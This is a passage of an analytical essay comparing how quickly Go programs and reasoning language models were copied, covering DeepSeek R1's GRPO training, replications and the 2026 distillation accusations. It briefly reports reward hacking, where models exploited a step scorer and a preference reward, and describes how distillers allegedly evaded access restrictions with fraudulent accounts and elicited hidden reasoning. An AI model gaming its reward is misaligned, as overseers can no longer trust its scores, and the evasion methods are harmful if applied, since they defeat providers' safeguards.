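OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning. Scores rose as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each problem. A rival could conclude that the approach worked and was worth scaling up. The announcement left out the learning algorithm, the rewards, the training problems and the size of the model.

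OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. DeepMind had been much more open about its Go programs, and Tencent largely followed its published design.

### The followers, from November 2024 to January 2025

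On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public on its chat site. The company said the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek used a smaller base model than its 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek 2.5 and let users read the full reasoning. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* said the model was weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding. Its author was still surprised, having thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

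Alibaba's Qwen team released its own preview, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of the month. In DeepSeek's later tests, it solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview. But it scored 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which o1-preview had scored 73.3%.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 in September, DeepSeek released the finished R1 and Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5%. September is the fairer starting point for measuring the lag, because OpenAI already had a model that scored 74.4% then. DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, and counting from that date would shorten the lag to five weeks.

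DeepSeek began the work behind R1 before o1 appeared in September, so it took longer than 130 days. The company had published its learning algorithm early in 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and it was already developing V3, the model it built R1 on. News of o1 may have led DeepSeek to put more computing into an idea it already had, much as Tencent turned its interest in Go into a serious project once DeepMind's paper appeared.

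### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. It started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a loop that DeepSeek ran 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its instructions are to reason first and then give a final answer, with tags marking where each part begins and ends.
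2. A program scores each answer. It rewards a correct final answer and also correct use of the tags.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the same question.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable.

The name of the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from the third step, which turns each answer's score into the advantage $A_i$ described earlier. Suppose the model writes only four answers and each reward is worth one point:

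| Answer | Correct? | Tags used properly? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the first answer's advantage is (2 − 1)/0.71, or 1.41. Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D\Big]$$

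Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Before any adjustment every $\rho_i$ is 1, and the advantages add up to zero. If an adjustment makes the first answer 20% more likely and the fourth 20% less likely, the first part of the formula rises to

$$\frac{1.2 \times 1.41 + 0 + 0 - 0.8 \times 1.41}{4} \approx 0.14$$

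The model therefore moves in that direction. The clipping removes the incentive to make a good answer more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely in one round, which limits how much a few lucky answers can change the model. The penalty $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave it a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

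GRPO has no value network, the counterpart of AlphaGo Zero's prediction of the winner. A value network for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, and judging a partial answer is especially hard when the model may later notice a mistake and start again. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, an older algorithm that uses a value network did considerably worse than GRPO when run with its usual settings, but nearly matched it after careful tuning. Leaving out the value network mainly saved computing and tuning, which matters a lot to a developer with few chips.

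During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. The answers also became longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, though nobody had given the model examples of checking its work. But some of the improvement depended on the engineers' decision to double the maximum answer length at step 8,200, after which performance jumped.

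R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. But R1-Zero got much less feedback from each answer than AlphaGo Zero got from each game, because it had no tree search like the one that gave AlphaGo Zero a target for every move.

DeepSeek tried to get similar step-by-step feedback and failed. Besides the tree search described earlier, it tried a network that scores each reasoning step, but found it hard to define a step, to tell whether one was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the scorer. Moonshot also trained Kimi k1.5 without tree search, a value network or step-by-step scores. This simplification, which both companies found, made the method easier to copy than AlphaGo Zero's.

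### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of the correct ones, had V3 rewrite them, and had people check the results. A copy of V3-Base trained only on these examples solved 59.0% of the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. R1 reached 79.8% after another round of training on about 800,000 examples and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

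The table compares R1 with V3, which shares its base model but did not go through R1's training, and with the December version of o1. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test (% correct or solved) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
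| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer, but was clearly behind on obscure facts and on editing code. This is roughly what we would expect if exact scores explain the speed of copying, though knowledge of obscure facts probably depends more on the base model than on the training rewards.

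R1 may have seen some of the test problems in training, but most of its gain over V3 was real. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical training data because they overlapped with tests, but admitted that its filter could miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after DeepSeek had trained the model. R1 solved 75% of these new problems, slightly fewer than o1's 80%, while V3 solved 22%.

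Results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, fit the theory less well. Four days after R1's release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model once the site had corrected for style. R1 had therefore also caught up in people's votes, which are much less exact than a mathematics score. The exact rewards can't fully explain this, because DeepSeek also used examples and preference judgments to make R1 pleasant to use.

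### The price of the reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's cost in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which Nature published on 17 September 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that the company had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

The training cost \$294,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour, with \$202,000 going to R1-Zero, \$10,000 to creating the training examples and \$82,000 to R1 itself. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about eight days on R1-Zero and a little over three days on R1. The total is between KataGo's \$25,000 and the \$1 million or more that Facebook's Go program would have cost at the same rate.

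Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the \$294,000 comes on top of roughly \$6 million for the base model. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. The figure is therefore the price of adding reasoning to a strong model that a company already owns. Such a company could copy o1's main advance for about 5% of what DeepSeek spent on V3's final training run.

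### What smaller groups could reproduce

DeepSeek released R1's weights, the code to run it and a detailed account of its training. Small groups began reproducing parts of the work almost immediately, as Pascutto had done with Leela Zero after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues released TinyZero in the same month as R1. They applied the R1-Zero approach to a 3-billion-parameter model playing Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and a run cost less than \$30. But Countdown is a single narrow puzzle, and a half-billion-parameter model failed to learn to reason even there. TinyZero showed that a student could see the method work, but it did not enable students to reproduce o1's abilities.

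Open-Reasoner-Zero, which appeared a few weeks later, was closer to the original in scale. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model for which DeepSeek had reported its own results, and got slightly better scores on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond in about a tenth as many training steps. That doesn't mean they used a tenth of the compute, because the number of answers per step varies between projects. They also released their code, data and weights, which makes this the best replication of the three. But it matched DeepSeek's smaller experiment, which had solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, rather than R1.

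The s1 project, by Muennighoff and colleagues, was very cheap for a different reason. It trained a Qwen model of the same size, without reinforcement learning, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about \$14 at \$2 per GPU-hour, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The \$14 excludes the cost of developing Google's model, so it is little evidence of what it costs to discover such reasoning from rewards alone.

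DeepSeek's own failures help explain why small projects fell short. It first tried reinforcement learning on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially, and V3-Base improved far more.

Part of the reason is that GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer among 16 is

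$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is 93% when $p$ is 15.6% (R1-Zero's initial average on AIME), 15% when $p$ is 1%, and under 2% when $p$ is 0.1%. Nearly all the computing used to train a weak model can therefore go to groups from which it learns nothing. Easier questions help, which is probably one reason TinyZero could use a small model.

What the base model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of the same model.

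### Does this training add ability or draw it out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new reasoning or only makes it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If it mostly draws out existing ability, anyone with a strong base model is close to having a reasoning model, and the main barrier to proliferation is the base model. If it teaches a lot of new reasoning, a leader can stay ahead by doing more reinforcement learning than followers can afford.

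Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in a few attempts, but their base models overtook them when both had enough attempts.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and a second problem in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model is far better. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the first problem and a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

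This is good evidence that much of the gain comes from using existing abilities more reliably. The gain still matters, because someone who asks for one answer is much better off when the success rate goes from 2% to 60%, and a person who can't recognise the correct answer can't pick it out of 256 attempts. Some of the base model's successes after many attempts may also be lucky guesses, if the questions are multiple-choice or have small whole-number answers.

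ProRL, an NVIDIA study from later that year, reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some tasks that it had failed before training no matter how many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where it had started out weak. Both findings can be right, because they come from different models and training runs. As a model gets better at problems it sometimes solves, it may learn steps that let it solve slightly harder ones. A short training run would end before the model had progressed far in this way.

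DeepSeek leans toward the view that V3-Base already had the ability before reinforcement learning. It says that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could therefore produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning selected the good ones. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have gained some of its knowledge indirectly from those models. The Qwen team released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so that model's improvement in the experiment can't have depended on training on o1's reasoning.

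This dispute doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero. Its network started with random play, so it had no existing ability to draw out and gained all its skill from training. For the same reason, the programs that followed it needed no base model.

### How close the parallel with Go is

As in Go, the method was simple, the rewards were exact, and others followed quickly. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". Only AlphaGo Zero's learning from success and failure carried over. R1 didn't need the search, and it wasn't trained through self-play.

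DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, while Fine Art needed eight months after the Lee Sedol match to play on level terms with the world's best humans. R1 came sooner even though OpenAI had not published its method and a follower needed a strong base model before it could start, two differences from Go that should have slowed followers down. Epoch AI cites reasoning models as evidence for a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too. R1 is a better test of this effect than Fine Art, because OpenAI revealed the result but only an outline of the method.

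A public success is probably only part of the explanation, though. Several companies already had good base models, relevant algorithms and teams working on mathematical reasoning. They had finished or begun the expensive part of the work for other reasons, so the four months cover only the last and cheapest stage. A company without a base model would have needed much longer. The episode therefore supports a narrow forecast that developers already near the frontier can copy a training advance within months if it costs little to add and is easy to test.

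The public also got a model much sooner than in Go. People waited 26 months after AlphaGo's match for ELF OpenGo, but they could download R1 on the day DeepSeek announced it. This was because the first company to catch up chose to release its weights, which Tencent had not done with Fine Art, and had little to do with how hard o1 was to copy. But R1 was far harder to run than a Go program. DeepSeek's instructions give an example with 16 H800 GPUs, so most people used the full model through a company's website.

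OpenAI kept releasing reasoning models, whereas DeepMind had retired from Go. R1 reached the level OpenAI had announced in September 2024, but OpenAI was already selling its next models, including o3-mini, which it released before the end of January 2025.

### Work with tools and software

Much of the work since R1 has been on agents, models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. Some agent tasks have checkable results, such as a repaired program that must pass its tests, but the checks are slower and less complete than in mathematics. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long, and it gave this as the reason R1 was not much better than V3 at such work.

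If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had needed five minutes of software tests, the tests would have taken about 440,000 machine-hours, three times the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for all of R1's training. Ordinary processors can run these tests more cheaply than GPUs, and many tests can run at once, but a follower still has to build the system that runs them.

A less exact score also makes reward hacking more likely. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the preference reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek could limit the damage by using that reward only briefly. A developer training an agent for weeks on tasks without a reliable test can't keep its use that brief. DeepSeek called such tasks an open challenge.

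Moonshot's 2025 report *Kimi K2* shows how much more a follower had to build for agents. The company built a large system to generate examples of tool use, then trained the model in real and simulated environments. Epoch AI expects other followers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning too, even if they can learn a good deal from a leader's outputs. Followers can't get the examples, environments or training from a published paper, as they could the rules of Go.

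More recently, Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without using the outputs of other companies' models. It solved 97.0% of the 2025 AIME but only 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult test of software engineering. The AIME score shows that a new competitor can get nearly full marks in competition mathematics without training on a leader's outputs. At that level the AIME can barely separate leaders from followers, just as matches against humans could not separate the best Go programs, but a leader could still score much higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Because the two tests differ in difficulty, the gap between the scores can't show how much the quality of the rewards matters.

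This is weaker evidence than R1 for how fast abilities spread, because neither company's report compares it with one clearly dated breakthrough by a leading developer. Altman's remark that several developers' models became good at coding at about the same time suggests that the lag for agents may also be months among the richest companies. For everyone else, the cost of environments and the slowness of tests are stronger reasons to expect a delay than anything in the Go record.

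## Learning from the leader's outputs in Go and in language models

A developer that can't build a leader's training tasks may instead be able to learn from the leader's answers through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Followers in Go reached DeepMind's level largely without it. In language models, it has become important enough for American and Chinese officials to argue about. If language-model followers stay close because of distillation, they depend on the leader in a way that Go's followers did not.

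### Two hundred games from DeepMind

DeepMind published roughly 200 AlphaGo games, including AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins and 50 games the program played against itself. At 200 moves a game, they contain about 40,000 positions. KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games and 241 million training examples, about 6,000 times the number of positions in the AlphaGo games. The published records also showed the move AlphaGo chose but not how its search had rated the alternatives.

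Followers didn't need more of the leader's games because a Go program can generate its own training data through search. The network learns from the moves that the search finds by looking ahead, and as the network improves, the search finds better moves.

Some followers learned from a stronger program once it was freely available. ELF OpenGo's 198–2 win over Leela Zero in May 2018 implies a lead of about 800 Elo points. The Leela Zero project then had some volunteers' computers play games using ELF's network, and added these games to its training data. Because Facebook had released the network itself, the volunteers could generate as many games as they liked, with the full search results for every position.

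The benefit Leela Zero got from ELF's games is hard to separate from that of the larger networks it later adopted. Those games weren't essential, though, since KataGo passed ELF without any outside games. Wu estimates that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero's multi-year run. Eric Jang's cheap rebuild in 2026, which used KataGo as an opponent, is a better example of a follower saving money by learning from a leader.

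A program can overtake the one it learns from if it has another source of strength, as happened in chess. Stockfish, for years the strongest chess program, uses a small neural network to judge positions. Its developers first trained such networks on Stockfish's own judgments, then switched to data from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that had applied AlphaZero's method to chess. Stockfish kept beating Leela in the main computer championship while learning from it. Its network is small enough to run very fast on an ordinary processor, so Stockfish could combine what it had learned from Leela with a search that examines far more positions than Leela's.

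### What passes through a text interface

In its original form, distillation uses the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gives word $k$ the probability $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, training adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

AlphaGo Zero's training formula contains the same term, with the result of its own search in the teacher's place.

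Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and 4% to everything else, while the student assigns 50%, 40% and 10%. Training moves the student's score for each option in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, $q_k - p_k$, which is +0.40 for Canberra, −0.34 for Sydney and −0.06 for everything else.

Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so a follower sees one word instead of the probabilities. In 90% of answers the word is Canberra, and the adjustments are +0.50, −0.40 and −0.10. In 6% it is Sydney, and training pushes the student toward the mistake. Over many answers, the adjustments average +0.40, −0.34 and −0.06. Text therefore teaches the student the same thing as the probabilities, but with more noise, and a follower can compensate by collecting more text.

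Copying a good answer also avoids much of the credit assignment problem, because every token of the teacher's answer is a separate training target, as every move was for AlphaGo Zero. The student doesn't have to find a correct answer by luck before it can start learning.

The follower cannot get the teacher's parameters or training tasks through the interface, and may not see the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on copied answers also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because a strong teacher rarely makes the same ones.

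### From imitating ChatGPT to copying R1

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of one model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, broad imitation closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Imitation worked better when aimed at a single task. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

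DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it trained several Qwen models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had also used for R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contain about 4 billion tokens, 27 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
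| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems after distillation from R1, but only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. For a small developer, distilling R1 was clearly better than repeating the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero.

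The smallest model kept most of R1's skill on MATH, the easier set of competition problems, but lost most of it on the harder ones. On GPQA, it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small models can store less knowledge, which limits how much they can learn from a teacher model.

Epoch AI says the Qwen models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples. If DeepSeek's account is right, an outsider who could read R1's complete answers could have done the same without access to its parameters.

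### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates from a few rough comparisons that distillation can cut the necessary compute several-fold. The distilled Qwen models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would have needed without distillation, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. These figures differ too much to justify relying on any single test.

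For broader ability, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, a fully open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, so for models of the same size, a sixth of the tokens means about a sixth of the compute. Olmo's developers also made other improvements, so this sixfold reduction is an upper limit on the effect of distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, a lead of about 40 Elo points, but the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially knowledge-heavy ones.

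A follower that learns from the leader's outputs still needs a strong base model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, Anthropic's model. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, but less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run. At \$15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for K3's output, 100 billion tokens would cost \$1.5 million, which is good value for a follower that has already paid for a base model.

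According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, the company also distils from other companies' models because this is far cheaper than hiring people to write examples. But the essay describes distilled data as mostly a way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which then produces the big gains in ability.

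### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

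The last column of the table uses the assumption behind Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax, 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after | Tokens, at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 34 billion |
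| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total would be less than half of what it used to train the Qwen models, so on these figures Claude's answers can't have supplied much of its training text. They may have helped in other ways. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would let Claude act as the reward model in DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Distillers can also have a leader's model write the practice tasks. In both cases the student model learns from its own attempts, and the leader's model provides the grading or the tasks, which in Go came from the score and the rules.

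On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of these campaigns, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's \$5.6 million cost figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data.

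The advisory is weak evidence for the claim that distillation is the core. It names many models that the companies allegedly used but doesn't measure how much any Chinese model gained from them. Its figure of billions of tokens over millions of requests suggests nearer 1,000 tokens per exchange than 10,000, which would shrink the totals in the table tenfold. It also lists Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although all three came out after DeepSeek first released those two models. DeepSeek later updated both, so the agencies may mean the newer versions, but data from GPT-5 can't explain how R1 caught up with o1.

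China's government denies wrongdoing. The day after the advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation itself as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, as quoted in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the legal status of distillation ambiguous.

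Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading companies routinely apply to their own models. It objects to the use of fake accounts and the violation of its terms of service. That objection is serious, but a model learns just as much from the answers however the company obtained them.

The best reporting on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In its story, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official says Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation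 is widespread, which is consistent with both accounts.

The companies on both sides of this dispute have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and heavy distillation would explain how Chinese companies progressed despite them. Chinese developers would rather get credit for their engineering. A more independent study by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues ranked Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 at or near the top for signs of distillation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. But these signs are ambiguous, because a model can also pick up another model's habits from web pages that contain that model's answers, as DeepSeek says happened with V3.

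The evidence supports the two insiders' view more than the official's. Distillation saves followers a lot of computing and money, but they have also published their own methods, and R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without copying worked solutions.

### Can a distiller get ahead?

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The White House had argued in an April memorandum that models built this way don't match the original's full performance and only seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example.

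Bessent would be roughly right about a follower that only copied, since it couldn't learn what its teacher didn't know. But the Chinese developers also do their own reinforcement learning and can draw on several teachers with different strengths. Stockfish overtook its teacher under similar conditions. A follower with far less computing power than the leaders may still find it hard to get ahead overall, but the reason would be its shortage of chips.

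American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American companies have built products on them. Among researchers, NVIDIA's ProRL study started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, and the American s1 project started from a Qwen model. Borrowing in this direction is much easier because the Chinese companies have released the parameters, as Facebook did with ELF OpenGo. Borrowers don't need false accounts and can see the models' full output probabilities.

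### If the American companies slowed down

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) considers what distillation means for proposals to slow AI development in the United States. A lag figure, such as the 93 days that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found for the best open-weight model, measures how far followers trail while the leaders are moving at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer think it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down.

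They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own computing, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning employees and Chinese researchers' use of American models to assist their work.

Whether a follower can overtake the leaders depends partly on how much of its progress comes from copying them. Suppose the leaders gain 12 points a year on some scale of ability, and a follower 6 points behind also gains 12 a year. The leaders then slow to 6 points a year. If all of the follower's progress is independent, it catches up after one year and then moves ahead. If only 4 of its 12 points are independent and the rest come from copying the leaders, it can close some of the gap but never pass them, because its independent progress is slower than theirs.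 In this simple model, the leaders can slow to the follower's independent pace without losing first place.

*America First*, an essay on the same proposals, points out that people who say Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models often also say that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. These claims are in tension, because if the first is true, an American slowdown might slow both countries. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

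Other American help, particularly smuggled chips, would continue during a slowdown. A follower's home-grown pace could also rise if the follower had to rely on it, and the disclosures so far don't measure that pace. Parrack (2026) relies less on that number in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which a few months' delay would not remove.

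After DeepMind, the leader in Go, retired AlphaGo, KataGo kept improving for years without new outputs from the leader. Its later networks are probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero's best, although the two never played each other. A language-model follower that lost its leader would find it much harder to keep improving outside mathematics and code, because in other areas it would have no simulator or exact score to replace the leader.

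### Withheld models and hidden reasoning

A leader could protect itself by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers. Followers could then distil only from whatever was on sale. If the leader held each model back for six months, anything that followers could learn only by copying would reach them about six months later. This defence would be expensive, because the leader would lose six months of sales on its best product. It would also be partial, because the agencies' lists of distilled models include small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which followers evidently still find worth copying.

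The leader gives up less by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI has done since it released o1-preview, but this did not prevent distillation. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and building 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a Qwen model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek later found another way around the hidden reasoning, by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there.

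A reconstruction like this may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but the difference hardly matters for training. If the question has a checkable answer, the follower can have its student model practise the reconstructed steps and keep only the kinds that lead to correct results. Since January 2025, followers have also been able to read R1's reasoning in full. In work with tools, much of what a follower wants to copy is visible, because a coding agent's customer has to receive the code and usually sees the commands the agent ran. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on this kind of work.

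The remaining defence is to find and block the distillers. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its identity checks and shared information with other companies. It caught MiniMax distilling its models before MiniMax released the resulting model. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil their training data, but it would harm any honest customer mistaken for a distiller. Because the resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, these measures seem more likely to make distillation more expensive than to end it.

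In mathematics and programming, a follower that lost access to the leader's outputs would probably manage, as the results of R1-Zero and Microsoft AI's model suggest. It would lose more in work that only experts can judge, because it would have to pay them to write and grade examples. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes a Chinese team that tried local data suppliers and gave up because the quality was poor. The Zyphra researcher thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this work, and that a domestic industry could grow quickly if developers needed one.

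## What other copied systems show about publication, cost and simulators

Superhuman Go programs may have spread so quickly because DeepMind published its methods, because the game has a perfect simulator and an exact score, or because a large company could afford the training. We can't tell which from Go alone. Other well-known AI systems lacked one or two of these advantages, and how fast rivals copied those systems gives some idea of which advantages mattered.

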